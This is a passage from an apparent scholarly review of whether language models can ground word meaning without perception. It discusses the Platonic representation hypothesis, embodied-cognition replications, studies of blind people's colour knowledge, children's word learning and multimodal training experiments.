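The gap between sensory and motor features and other features has shrunk as models have improved, at least in ratings. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the median for sensory and motor features rose by 0.22, and the median for the others rose by 0.13. Movements of the legs and torso, smell, and the sounds of particular instruments have remained difficult for models longer than colour has. People seldom describe these in detail and have no common notation for most of them.

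### Plato's cave

Other research compares text models with image models instead of with people. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", named after Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows of real things. They suggested that text and images are like different shadows of the same world, so networks' representations should become more alike as the networks get better at predicting either one. If so, it wouldn't matter much in the long run whether a model learned from words or pictures.

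*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huh and colleagues tested whether language models and image models find the same things similar. They took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. For each image, an image model picked the ten most similar images, and a language model picked the ten captions most similar to that image's caption. The score is the share of items that appear in both lists. Two models that agreed perfectly would score 1, and chance would give about 0.01. In Koepke and colleagues' version, a typical pair of models scored 0.135, which means the lists shared between one and two items out of ten on average. Huh and colleagues had found that better language models scored higher.

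Koepke and colleagues object that 1,024 images are too few for a demanding test. If the collection contains only a handful of cars, those will be a car's nearest neighbours in both models, because nothing else is closer. In a much larger collection, the nearest neighbour in the image model can be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it can be a caption about the same make of car, so the two no longer match even though both are reasonable.

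Enlarging the collection to 15 million items lowered the score for agreement between text and image models from 0.135 to 0.008. Collection size alone can't explain the drop, because pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. Agreement between text and images remained steady when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of it. The text and image models were similar in which things they represented as broadly alike, but differed in the details.

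Longer captions raised the agreement between text and image models only up to a point. It stopped rising with captions of 100 to 250 words, still well below the agreement between two image models. Within a single category of object, text and image models reached 77% to 85% of the agreement between image models, but for the ordering of all the images together, they reached only 51% to 58%. Fine distinctions therefore don't fully explain the gap.

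The upward trend has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models. Models that beat the 2024 study's best model on tests of reasoning and knowledge didn't agree more with the image model, although the old trend predicted they would. The trend partly continued when models were compared on the measures of text prediction that Huh and colleagues had used.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity rise merely because networks get larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent similarity in overall arrangement disappeared, but text and image models still matched in which things were neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that the neighbourhoods in that study were as broad as those in the original study. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*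 (2026) similarly finds that the similarity between models and the advantage of larger models both weaken when two models must also match in how similar the neighbours are.

The hypothesis also has defenders. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that the agreement between vision and language models reflects subtle distinctions that people make. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models of every kind are converging on the structure of language. If that were true, agreement between text and image models would be weaker evidence that text captures the visual world, because it would come from image models taking on the structure of language.

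A more basic reason for caution about these scores is that the captions were written for the images, so pictures of cars tend to have captions about cars. A language model that groups captions by topic will agree with an image model to some extent even if it has no information about what cars look like. Grouping by topic most easily produces broad agreement, which is the kind that survives the criticism.

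### A map with no anchor

Even if a text-only model arranged colours, sounds and objects exactly as people do, one could still object that the same relations can fit more than one set of things. The swapped ratings for smell and taste show how this could happen. So do Patel and Pavlick's rotated worlds, in which GPT-3 matched the same relations to the wrong colours almost as easily as to the right ones.

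*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the Platonic hypothesis on the grounds that researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation of reality unless something determines what a network's states are about. Piantadosi and Hill would be less troubled by this, since they think a map with the right structure already contains much of the meaning of "red".

Patel and Pavlick suggest, however, that a text-only model could learn to connect a whole domain to the world from a few examples, instead of learning every word from scratch. For example, someone who already knows how the eight compass directions are related doesn't need to be shown all of them. On this view, a model can learn most of what it needs from text, and needs experience only to learn which way the directions point.

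Matching words with images may sometimes require no examples of which belong together. An irregular shape may fit onto its copy in only one way, while a circle of evenly spaced points fits in many. Koepke and colleagues mention researchers who matched images with text using only the relations within each set, which is close to the test that Bender and Koller called ridiculous. So far the method has worked only in restricted settings, such as sets of a hundred categories, and Koepke and colleagues say that such results don't carry over to realistic collections. The method also needs a set of images, which a text-only model doesn't have. The relations it has learned among words might fit the visible world in only one way, but the model would still need some contact with that world to find the fit.

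## What people who lack a sense or a movement know about words

Arguments for grounding often assume that people's word meanings depend on contact with the visible world, which text-only models lack. If that is wrong, a model without perception might still have meanings much like ours. Psychologists can test the assumption by studying people who have never seen a colour or who were born without hands.

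### Does understanding "kick" involve the leg?

If concepts re-enact perception and movement, as Barsalou argued, the brain must learn to connect words with both. The neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller proposed how it could. A child often hears "kick" while kicking, so the brain cells that respond to the word and the cells that move the leg are active together, and the connections between them grow stronger. Eventually the word alone activates the movement cells, and on this theory their activity is part of understanding the word.

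In 2004 Pulvermüller and two colleagues scanned the brains of people reading words like "lick", "pick" and "kick". The words activated areas close to or overlapping those that move the tongue, the fingers and the feet. *Action-Sentence Compatibility* describes a further experiment in which researchers stimulated these areas. When they stimulated the arm area, people recognised words for arm actions faster than words for leg actions. Stimulating the leg area had the opposite effect.

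Some of the best-known evidence came from a simpler 2002 experiment by Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak, in which people judged whether sentences made sense. Some sentences described a movement towards the reader, such as "Art handed you the pen", and others a movement away, such as "You handed Art the pen". To answer yes, people had to move a hand either towards the body or away from it, and they were faster when this matched the direction in the sentence. The effect was 155 milliseconds, or about 9% of the average response time. Glenberg and Kaschak proposed that people had mentally simulated the handing over, which prepared them to move the same way.

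Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, repeated a later version of this experiment in 18 laboratories, with 1,278 people in the final analysis. Glenberg also took part. The researchers announced their methods in advance and said that they would treat any effect under 50 milliseconds as negligible. These are the average times, in milliseconds, that the 903 native speakers of English took to begin their movement:

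| | Hand moves towards the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes a movement towards you | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence describes a movement away from you | 1,941 | 1,942 |

The two matching combinations average 1,935 milliseconds, as do the two mismatching ones. The 375 non-native speakers showed no effect either, and none of the 18 laboratories found a reliable one.

*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper, objects that the average may hide differences between people. In almost every laboratory, individual scores formed two clusters, one showing the expected effect and the other its reverse. The procedure was also complicated, since people had to listen to a sentence, decide whether to respond and check a coloured square to find out which way to move. But the two clusters could also result from how sentences were assigned. Each person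 heard a given sentence in only one of the four combinations, so someone whose matching sentences happened to be ones that people respond to slowly would seem to show a reverse effect. Morey and colleagues found signs that differences between sentences made results from this kind of experiment less reliable.

Even a reliable effect would have been hard to interpret. *Sentence-based mental simulations* points out that many of the original sentences ended in phrases like "to you" or "to Andy", so people may have been reacting to the last few words rather than to the meaning of the whole sentence. Morey and colleagues conclude that their result undermines this kind of experiment but has no clear implications for the brain scans.

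### Cause or consequence

Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza had already offered a different explanation of the scans in 2008. Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell, but nobody thinks that a dog recognises a bell by salivating. Likewise, a person might understand "kick" through an abstract concept, and activity might then spread from that concept to the motor system. Mahon and Caramazza thought this activity could enrich the concept, for example with details of a particular kick, but that someone who lost the activity would keep the concept.

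*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* separates three possibilities: re-enactment may be necessary for understanding, may help without being necessary, or may do nothing for it. The motor areas could be active in any of these cases, so a scan can't distinguish between them. The stimulation experiment is better evidence that re-enactment helps, because stimulating the motor areas changed how quickly people recognised words. It doesn't show that anyone would fail to understand "kick" without those areas.

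Researchers can test whether re-enactment is necessary by studying someone who has never made the movement. Vannuscorps, Andres and Pillon (2014), in *Is motor knowledge part and parcel of the concepts of manipulable artifacts?*, studied a man born without upper limbs. He used some everyday objects with his feet and had never been able to use others. If knowing how to handle an object were part of its concept, he should have found the objects he used easier to name from pictures. The researchers detected no such advantage. They studied only one man and could have missed a small difference, but he clearly knew the words for things he had never handled.

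People born without upper limbs recognise mimed hand actions as efficiently as other people do, even though they could never imitate them, according to *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*. The same research found that being able to simulate a movement helps in difficult conditions. It tested actions, not words, but the result fits the middle possibility, that re-enactment helps without being necessary.

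Some adults lose skilled movement after a stroke. A person with this condition, called apraxia, may be unable to use a hammer properly even though the arm isn't paralysed, and may still be able to name the hammer and say what it is for. Negri and colleagues (2007), in *What is the role of motor simulation in action and object recognition?*, tested 37 stroke patients. Those who were worse at using objects also tended to be worse at recognising them, as the embodied theory predicts. But some patients who had trouble using objects had no trouble recognising them, which shouldn't happen if recognition requires the ability to carry out the movement. A defender of the theory can reply that these patients had decades of experience with hammers before the stroke, and may have needed that experience to learn what the words mean even if they no longer depend on it.

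That reply makes children an important test. In *Embodied language and early motor restriction*, Kadieva, Blagoveshchensky and colleagues (2026) review studies, mostly their own, of children who have had limited use of their arms since birth. Some had nerve damage from the delivery and others were born with stiff joints and weak muscles. They thought of fewer words in a given category than other children their age did, especially for actions and occupations. They also had more trouble matching actions with objects, such as switching on a light with a light bulb. Recordings of their brain activity showed a weaker and later response to verbs for hand actions, but a normal response to verbs for leg actions.

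A general delay in development wouldn't explain the difference between hand verbs and leg verbs, so this difference is good evidence that movement affects how children learn words for movements. The other results are harder to interpret. The children also did worse at listing animals, remembering numbers and thinking of words that begin with T. Kadieva and colleagues acknowledge that children with disabilities often spend long periods in hospital and less time with other children, which could hold back their language generally. They cite another study in which children born with a limb deficiency and given artificial limbs early had no comparable difficulties. In all these studies, the children with restricted movement did have the hand words, but knew them less well or were slower to access what they knew.

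*Flexible and fine-grained simulation of speed in language processing* cites similar evidence from adults. People with Parkinson's disease had particular trouble understanding verbs, and keeping an arm still for a short time affected people's judgments of arm verbs but not of leg verbs. The second result is more useful, because Parkinson's disease also affects parts of the brain that don't control movement. *Brain Signatures of Embodied Semantics and Language*, another consensus paper, describes the evidence from people with sensory and motor impairments as mixed. It is mixed on how much re-enactment contributes, but people do seem able to understand words for actions they have never performed.

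### What blind people know about colour

John Locke thought that a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be a word for their texture. Colour is a useful test because a blind person can feel the shape of a cup but can learn its colour only from what people say.

In the 1970s Gloria Marmor asked blind and sighted people which colours resemble each other. The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision* reports that the answers of people blind from early in life were very similar to those of sighted people, but varied more. When Marmor asked the blind participants how they knew, they mentioned chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and advice on how to dress to please sighted people.

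Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, compared the meanings that 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people gave to verbs of seeing, touching, and giving off light or sound. Both groups distinguished a flash from a glow, and staring, which is intense and lasts a while, from peeking, which is brief. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes the two groups' judgments of which words are similar as virtually indistinguishable.

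Blind and sighted people differ when researchers ask about particular things. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They also measured how easily sighted people could put each property into words, giving a higher score when people used few words and agreed on which ones.

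| Animals sorted by | Agreement between blind and sighted groups (rank correlation) | Ease of putting into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about colour, even though it is the easiest of the three to describe. If they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed most about colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, but 90% knew that pigeons have feathers. Asked for the odd one out in shape among a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, most blind people chose the giraffe, which isn't a bird. Most sighted people chose the parrot, presumably because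 giraffes and ostriches both have long necks and long legs. Inference can also be more accurate than sight. Shark scales are too fine to see easily, and most sighted people said that sharks have skin, but more than half of the blind participants correctly said scales.

Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that colours are easy to describe but that people seldom mention an animal's usual colour. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the same 30 animals. For 23 of them, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one, as in "white elephant", and only a quarter of all colour descriptions gave the typical colour. This is reporting bias again, so blind people may learn from descriptions after all but hear misleading ones. Ostarek and colleagues add that before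 people can infer anything from a hippo being a mammal, they have to learn that it is one, probably also from language.

In another reply, *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan suggested that blind people might get much of their knowledge from statistics about which words occur together, which word embeddings also use. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) answered that a learner would get more from text by making inferences, for example that bears have fur if lions do. The two proposals are compatible, and in both, most of the knowledge comes from language.

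Kim and Bedny's later work on colour makes inference look more important. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a study in which 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people named the usual colours of 54 kinds of object. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and were less sure about two books. The researchers then described invented objects, such as a green gem that people used for power, and asked how likely the next one was to be the same colour. The two groups made similar predictions. They also explained colours in similar ways, such as by saying that a colour makes an object easier to see.

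Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, said in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that talking to people conveys this kind of understanding better than it conveys arbitrary facts about colours. Locke expected nearly the opposite, that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but wouldn't understand what that meant.

Still, blind people may use what they know differently from sighted people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people mimed as often as sighted people for objects they could handle, but less often for animals. *Brain Signatures of Embodied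 Semantics and Language* reports that colour words activate visual areas of the brain in sighted people, while people born blind seem to rely more on areas usually associated with word meaning. So sighted people may well re-enact seeing red when they understand "red", but blind people can understand a great deal about red without doing so.

### From blind people to language models

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman and others at Bedny's laboratory gave the same test to 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and a language model. The test asked how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes. Having many colours is useful for one object in each pair, such as a book of fairy tales, but not for the other, such as an instruction manual.

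Blind people's estimates correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a reference group of sighted people, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both blind and sighted people gave more colours to objects for which colours are useful, and the difference was the same in both groups. Blind people explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours attract children's attention, while sighted people often mentioned books they had owned.

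GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.50 with those of both groups and showed the same difference between the two kinds of object. But it was very wrong about some objects, such as scrapbook tape, to which it gave far too many colours. When asked to explain its answer for the instruction manual, it referred to "most I've seen", so its explanations are poor evidence of how it arrived at its numbers.

Hauptman and colleagues also looked at the difference in colours within each pair. On this measure GPT-4 matched blind people (0.60) better than it matched sighted people (0.23). We would expect this if GPT-4 and blind people had both learned about colours from language. But there were only 30 pairs, so the gap may be partly due to chance. Hauptman and colleagues also describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, while the researchers who compared models' ratings of 4,442 words classed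 GPT-4 as trained on images too. If their version was trained on images, the result is weaker evidence about what can be learned from text.

Language models and blind people also make different mistakes. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 gives the right colour even for the axolotl, a pink salamander. A model trained on billions of sentences can pick up facts that no person would hear often enough to remember. The blind participants knew fewer colours, but they could explain why objects have the colours they do and apply that understanding to objects nobody had told them about. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 has anything like this understanding or gets the same results from its much larger store of examples.

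The studies of blind people are good evidence that a word for something visible can have meaning for someone who has never seen it, but weaker evidence that a learner could do without perception altogether. A blind person who hears that a ball is round has felt round things. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) discusses associations such as red with heat and blue with cold, which many people blind from birth share with sighted people. Someone who has burned a finger can connect hearing that red is hot with that sensation. A text-only model can learn that "red" goes with "hot" and "hot" with "oven", but this only connects words to other words, as in Harnad's Chinese dictionary.

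Studies of people who lack one sense, or one kind of movement, can't show whether someone could learn what words mean without any senses or movement, because their other senses may make up for what is missing. Even Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned the word "water" while water ran over one hand and her teacher spelled the word into the other. No person has ever had only text to learn from, so evidence from people can't directly show what such a learner would understand.

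Very young children do seem to rely on perception for many of their first words. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) studied children born deaf or blind. In a summary published by the International Congress of Infant Studies, the researchers say that the children were more likely to produce words for things they could perceive. This finding and the adults' near-normal knowledge of verbs like "sparkle" fit Harnad's proposal that only some words need direct experience. But the finding doesn't show that every learner has to start with perception. Toddlers may need it to get started because they hear very little language compared with what a model is trained on.

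### Children who learn from a screen

Blind people also learn about words by talking with others. The people who told Marmor's participants about rubies could answer their questions. Bisk and colleagues' slogan about radio and television is based partly on studies of children who heard language without taking part in it.

*Language learning with restricted input* (Sachs, Bard and Johnson, 1981) describes Jim, a hearing boy whose deaf parents did not sign to him. He heard English mainly from television. When the researchers met him, at three years and nine months, he could speak, but he put words together in ways other children don't, such as "I want that make". These odd constructions disappeared soon after an adult began talking with him regularly. His younger brother, who had Jim to talk to, never developed them.

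Jim's case suggests that children learn grammar poorly from television. It shows less about word meaning, since he had learned enough words to make himself understood and had spent some time with other children. His parents also gave him no full language of any kind, so he lacked much more than conversation in English.

Babies gradually stop distinguishing speech sounds that their own language doesn't use. In a controlled experiment, *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (2003), Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had Mandarin speakers read to and play with nine-month-old American babies in twelve 25-minute sessions over about a month. Afterwards the babies could distinguish two Mandarin sounds as well as babies in Taiwan could. Other babies, who watched the same speakers on video or heard only the audio, did no better than babies whose sessions had been in English.

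The closest comparison for words is *Skype Me!* (2014) by Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff, a study of 36 children aged between two and two and a half. An adult taught some of them new verbs in person and others over a video call. A third group watched a recording of a video call with another child. The children learned the verbs in person and over the call, but not from the recording. They could therefore learn from a screen as long as the person on it responded to them.

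Children can learn some words without taking part in a conversation. In *Learning Words through Overhearing* (2001), Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan found that two-year-olds could learn the name of a new object when one adult used it while talking to another. In *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village* (2020), Casillas, Brown and Levinson found that adults in a Mexican farming community seldom spoke directly to small children, who still began to talk at about the usual ages. Older children can also learn words from television. *Words from "Sesame Street"* (1990) found that children who watched more of the programme between the ages of three and five later had larger vocabularies. The claim that children must take part to learn language is therefore roughly true of babies learning sounds and toddlers learning verbs from a recording, but too strong for children in general.

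It is even less clear that this applies to machines. The children who watched the recording in *Skype Me!* saw and heard nearly everything that the child on the original call had. They didn't learn from it, but another learner might have. Similarly, *Two Are Better Than One* (2018), by Lytle, Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl, found that babies' brain activity showed stronger signs of learning Mandarin sounds from video when another baby was with them. The other baby knew no Mandarin, so it can't have supplied any information about the sounds. More likely, company made the babies more alert or more interested.

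A network can't lose interest, because training makes it predict every word of a recording whether or not anyone responds to it. GPT-3 learned to write grammatical English from text alone, which no infant could do. These experiments on children's need for company may therefore mostly show what keeps a child attending and learning. They don't test whether a learner that attends to everything would still miss something about words because it could never reply.

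## What images and video add to word learning

A text-only model has no contact with the visible world, and the obvious remedy is to give it pictures. Pictures could help a model learn words in three ways. The model may learn to name what it sees. Its representations of words may improve, which would show even in text-only tests. Or it may need less language to reach a given level, as McClelland and colleagues hoped. Researchers have good evidence that pictures teach naming. The evidence for the other two benefits is much weaker, and some of it is against them.

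### Two training methods

The matching method, best known from OpenAI's CLIP, uses two networks. One turns an image into an embedding *v*, and the other turns a caption into an embedding *u* of the same length. Training takes a batch of *N* image-caption pairs and scores every image against every caption by multiplying their embeddings together, much as word2vec does with words. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce. For the images it is

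L(images) = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [ exp(*v*ᵢ·*u*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ᵢ·*u*ⱼ / τ) ]

The fraction in square brackets is the probability the model gives to image *i*'s own caption, out of all the captions in the batch. A smaller τ makes small differences in score count for more. A second loss, L(captions), is calculated the same way from the probability the model gives to each caption's own image, out of all the images in the batch. The total loss is the average of the two.

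Take a batch of two pairs, with invented scores:

| | "look at the ball" | "there's the kitty" |
|---|---|---|
| picture of a ball | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| picture of a cat | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With τ = 0.1, the probability of the correct caption for the ball picture is exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(3)) ≈ 0.88. The cat picture has the same score with both captions, so the probability of its correct caption is 0.5. The image loss is the average of −log 0.88 and −log 0.5, or about 0.41. In the columns, the probability of the correct picture for each caption is 0.73, so the caption loss is about 0.31. The total loss is the average of the two, 0.36. Training can reduce it by raising the scores of the true pairs and lowering those of the false ones. If the true pairs scored 0.6 and the false ones 0.1, the loss would be less than 0.01.

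The network can learn which word in "look at the ball" names the ball without being told, because over many pairs "ball" appears often with balls, while "look" appears with many different things. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning and have long argued about how much of children's word learning it explains.

The other method keeps next-word prediction. A vision network turns the picture into one or more embeddings, and the language model treats these as if they came before the first word of the caption. The loss for each word is

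−log P(word | image, earlier words).

Suppose the caption is "a dog catches a frisbee". The model might give "frisbee" a probability of 0.30 from the words alone and 0.90 with the picture, which would cut the loss on that word from 1.20 to 0.11. But if the model already gives the second "a" a probability of 0.95 from the earlier words, the picture can reduce the loss on it by at most 0.05. Training therefore pushes the model to use the picture only for words that are hard to predict from the rest of the caption.

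### One child's head camera

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how many words a simple network could learn from one child's experience. They used 61 hours of recordings from a camera that a child named Sam occasionally wore on his head in 2013 and 2014, when he was between 6 and 25 months old (Scientific American, *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*). The 61 hours were about 1% of his waking life in that period.

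They paired 600,000 still frames from the video with 37,500 transcribed utterances. They first trained a vision network on Sam's recordings alone, without labels, and then used the matching method to connect frames with utterances. The model handled language very simply. Each word had one embedding, and an utterance's embedding was the average of its words' embeddings, so word order had no effect.

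In the test, the network received a word and four frames and had to choose the frame that showed the thing named. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The test covered 22 concepts that were common in Sam's recordings:

| Network | Correct |
|---|---|
| Trained on Sam's frames and utterances | 61.6% |
| The same, with frames and utterances paired at random | 26.7% |
| The same, with an untrained vision network | 38.0% |
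| CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web | 66.7% |

The random pairing destroyed only the connection between the pictures and the sentences, so the network must have learned from which pictures and sentences occurred together. According to some theories, children need built-in assumptions about words, such as that different words have different meanings. This network had no such assumptions and still learned some nouns, which is good evidence that a learner can start without them.

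The near-tie with CLIP is less impressive than it looks, because the test frames came from Sam's own surroundings. On photographs of 64 kinds of object against a white background, the network scored 34.7% and CLIP 99.4%. Some of the objects' names, such as "kayak" and "pizza", had occurred only three times in the recordings. Even in familiar surroundings the network made some odd mistakes, such as connecting "hand" with sand, because people mostly said "hand" when Sam was playing with sand.

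Linda Smith, a psychologist at Indiana University, told Scientific American that the study was an elegant demonstration but not sufficient evidence of how children learn. Brenden Lake, who worked on the study, said that the words the network found easy weren't the ones children learn fastest. The computational linguist Eva Portelance pointed out that it covered only nouns for physical objects. Vong and colleagues acknowledged that still frames are a poor source for verbs. They also noted that the network received transcripts of speech, already divided into words, and went over the same data many times.

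Another of their caveats matters more for the role of interaction. Sam controlled the camera, and the network could not. He looked at things and moved towards them, and the adults around him responded. Some of the network's success probably depends on how his behaviour shaped the recordings.

Vong and Lake also tested whether Sam was an unusual case, and whether the network did well because its test frames came from the videos it had trained on. They used software to transcribe about 500 hours of recordings from Sam and two other children, and trained a separate network for each child. With 41 concepts, the best networks scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view.

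A network trained on videos of Sam that did not overlap with the test videos scored 57.1%, about the same as the 56.9% for one trained on the original videos with the same kind of transcript. Training on all of Sam's videos, about 3.5 times as much data as in the original study, raised the score only to 63.2%. Vong and Lake suggest that the gain was small because the new videos were too much like the old ones, or because some test items, such as "floor", are ambiguous for any model. CLIP scored only 66.7% on the same test, which makes the second explanation plausible.

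### Forty-eight children and better vision

In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children, about 40 times as much as the study of Sam, to test whether such networks were limited by too little data or by poor vision. To separate the two, they trained the vision networks, froze them, and then trained only the connection with words. Some vision networks learned from 1.7 billion internet images, and others only from the children's videos.

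With the best internet-trained vision, the network chose the right photograph from a set of four 81.6% of the time for 60 common objects. With vision learned from the children's videos, it did better than guessing but scored far lower at every amount of data. The weaker vision networks could still sort the clean test photographs into categories almost perfectly, but they fell behind when the network had to learn words from cluttered rooms. The difference also appeared in a test that used frames from children's cameras, so the test photographs' resemblance to internet pictures can't fully explain it.

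Children's experience contains enough information to connect many nouns with objects, but the best demonstration relies on a vision network trained on more photographs than any child could look at. Frank and colleagues leave open whether children learn to see this well from experience alone or partly inherit the ability.

Most of what people said in the videos was of little use for learning to name things. Frank and colleagues used Gemini, a commercial model, to identify utterances that referred to something visible in their frames, and it picked out 10% of them. Comparison with human judges suggests that the true figure is nearer 16%. A network trained only on the utterances Gemini picked out scored 88.8%, better than one trained on everything. Removing these utterances from the full data reduced accuracy dramatically, while removing an equal number of others improved it slightly. Video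 from one or a few children was about as useful as the same amount from many.

Even a useful utterance doesn't show the network where to look. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) proposes building in a preference for objects. The system picks out possible objects, follows them through the few seconds around an utterance, and matches the utterance with this set of tracked objects instead of one whole frame. The idea fits the finding about useful utterances, but Frank and colleagues tried simpler versions of it with limited success. Letting the network choose the best-matching part of a frame helped modestly, and only in some cases. Letting it search five seconds before and after the utterance helped mainly the networks that already had good vision.

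All these tests measure only a basic kind of naming, since a network can pick the photograph of a ball out of four without knowing what a ball is for. Lake and Murphy's objection therefore still stands (their example was a network that couldn't caption pictures of makeshift umbrellas). But a network can learn to match a noun to how a thing looks from a few dozen hours of messy home video, which few people would have predicted in 2020.

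### How a scene reaches a word

A network that names things correctly must carry information from the picture to the word. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts that do this. (This is not the Wu who trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings.) They first used transcripts of adults talking with children to build a setting simple enough to examine closely. The transcripts include notes on the scene, for example that a child takes a book from its mother.

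The researchers gave each word two separate code numbers, one for when it appeared in a scene note and another for when someone said it. The two codes for "book" had no more in common than the codes for "book" and "Tuesday", so the network had to learn any connection between them. The researchers then trained small transformers from scratch to predict the next word, without instructing them to connect scenes with speech.

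For the test, they wrote passages such as a scene note that the child asked for a new book, followed by the child saying "I love this book". They measured the network's surprisal at the spoken word "book", which is −log P(book) and so is lower when the network gives the word a higher probability. Then they replaced "book" in the scene note with "toy" and measured the surprisal at the spoken "book" again. They did this for 100 nouns, each with ten contexts and 99 wrong substitutes.

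As training went on, the network's surprisal at a word fell when the scene matched the word, but soon stopped falling when it didn't. Early on, co-occurrence explained part of this difference, because the network did better on words whose two forms often appeared near each other. Later, that relationship weakened while the benefit of a matching scene kept growing, so the network had learned something more general than which pairs were frequent.

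The mechanism was probably in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that each handle one of a word's queries in one layer. In a 12-layer network, Wu and colleagues found a few heads, mostly in the seventh and eighth layers, that carried information from the scene word to the position just before the spoken word. They call these aggregate heads. Other heads, in the third and fourth layers, collected information from the earlier words into the scene word.

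Finding heads that look right doesn't prove that the network depends on them, so the researchers switched them off by setting their output to zero:

| | Surprisal at the right word |
|---|---|
| Network intact | 4.77 |
| Aggregate heads off | 5.62 |
| Same number of random heads off | 4.76 |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the network assigned the right word less than half its previous probability on average. Switching off the heads that collected information in earlier layers did not cause a similar drop, perhaps because the scene notes were so simple that there was little to collect.

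Arguably, nothing in this experiment was grounded. The "scene" was a string of code numbers, and Harnad's dictionary learner also connects some code numbers with others. Wu and colleagues partly concede this, saying that the experiment can be seen as a study of how a network binds symbols to one another. Their second experiment is more convincing because it used photographs and conversations about them. The vision network had learned from images alone, so it could not have introduced any language. To create a mismatch, they used an image generator to paint over the object in question. A matching scene still helped, though less than in the first experiment. Switching off about 13 aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, while switching off random heads raised it to 7.87.

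The result also depended on the type of network. Mamba-2, a newer design that isn't a transformer, learned the connection, but an LSTM did not. An LSTM is an older design that reads one word at a time and compresses everything it has read into a single running summary. The LSTM learned which words occurred together but hardly used the scene to predict speech. Wu and colleagues think this is because an LSTM can't retrieve a particular item from its context. So a learner needs both the right experience and some way to find the relevant part of the scene when the word comes up.

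This study would pass several of the checks in Quigley and Maynard's audit, because the network learned the mechanism itself and performed worse without it. But the experiments used small networks. The researchers found similar heads in LLaVA, a full-sized model that accepts images, but didn't switch them off there. A model that has a mechanism for using the picture may also still not rely on it when the text suggests a different answer, as Xie and Alanwar's tests with the ruled line showed.

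### Do pictures improve the words themselves?

Suppose two people read the same book, but only one has the illustrated edition. If pictures improve understanding of word meanings in general, the reader who had them should do better even on a test without pictures. Comparing commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can't show whether this holds for language models, because they differ in more than whether they were trained on pictures.

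In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) ran a controlled comparison of small networks trained with and without pictures. The training sets ranged from 4,300 to 2.1 million captioned pictures (64,000 to 32 million words of captions). Some networks saw only the captions. Others also saw the pictures, and learned either to match them with captions or to predict the words of the captions. In another version, the researchers used each word of a caption as a separate label for the picture, so the network couldn't learn from how words go together.

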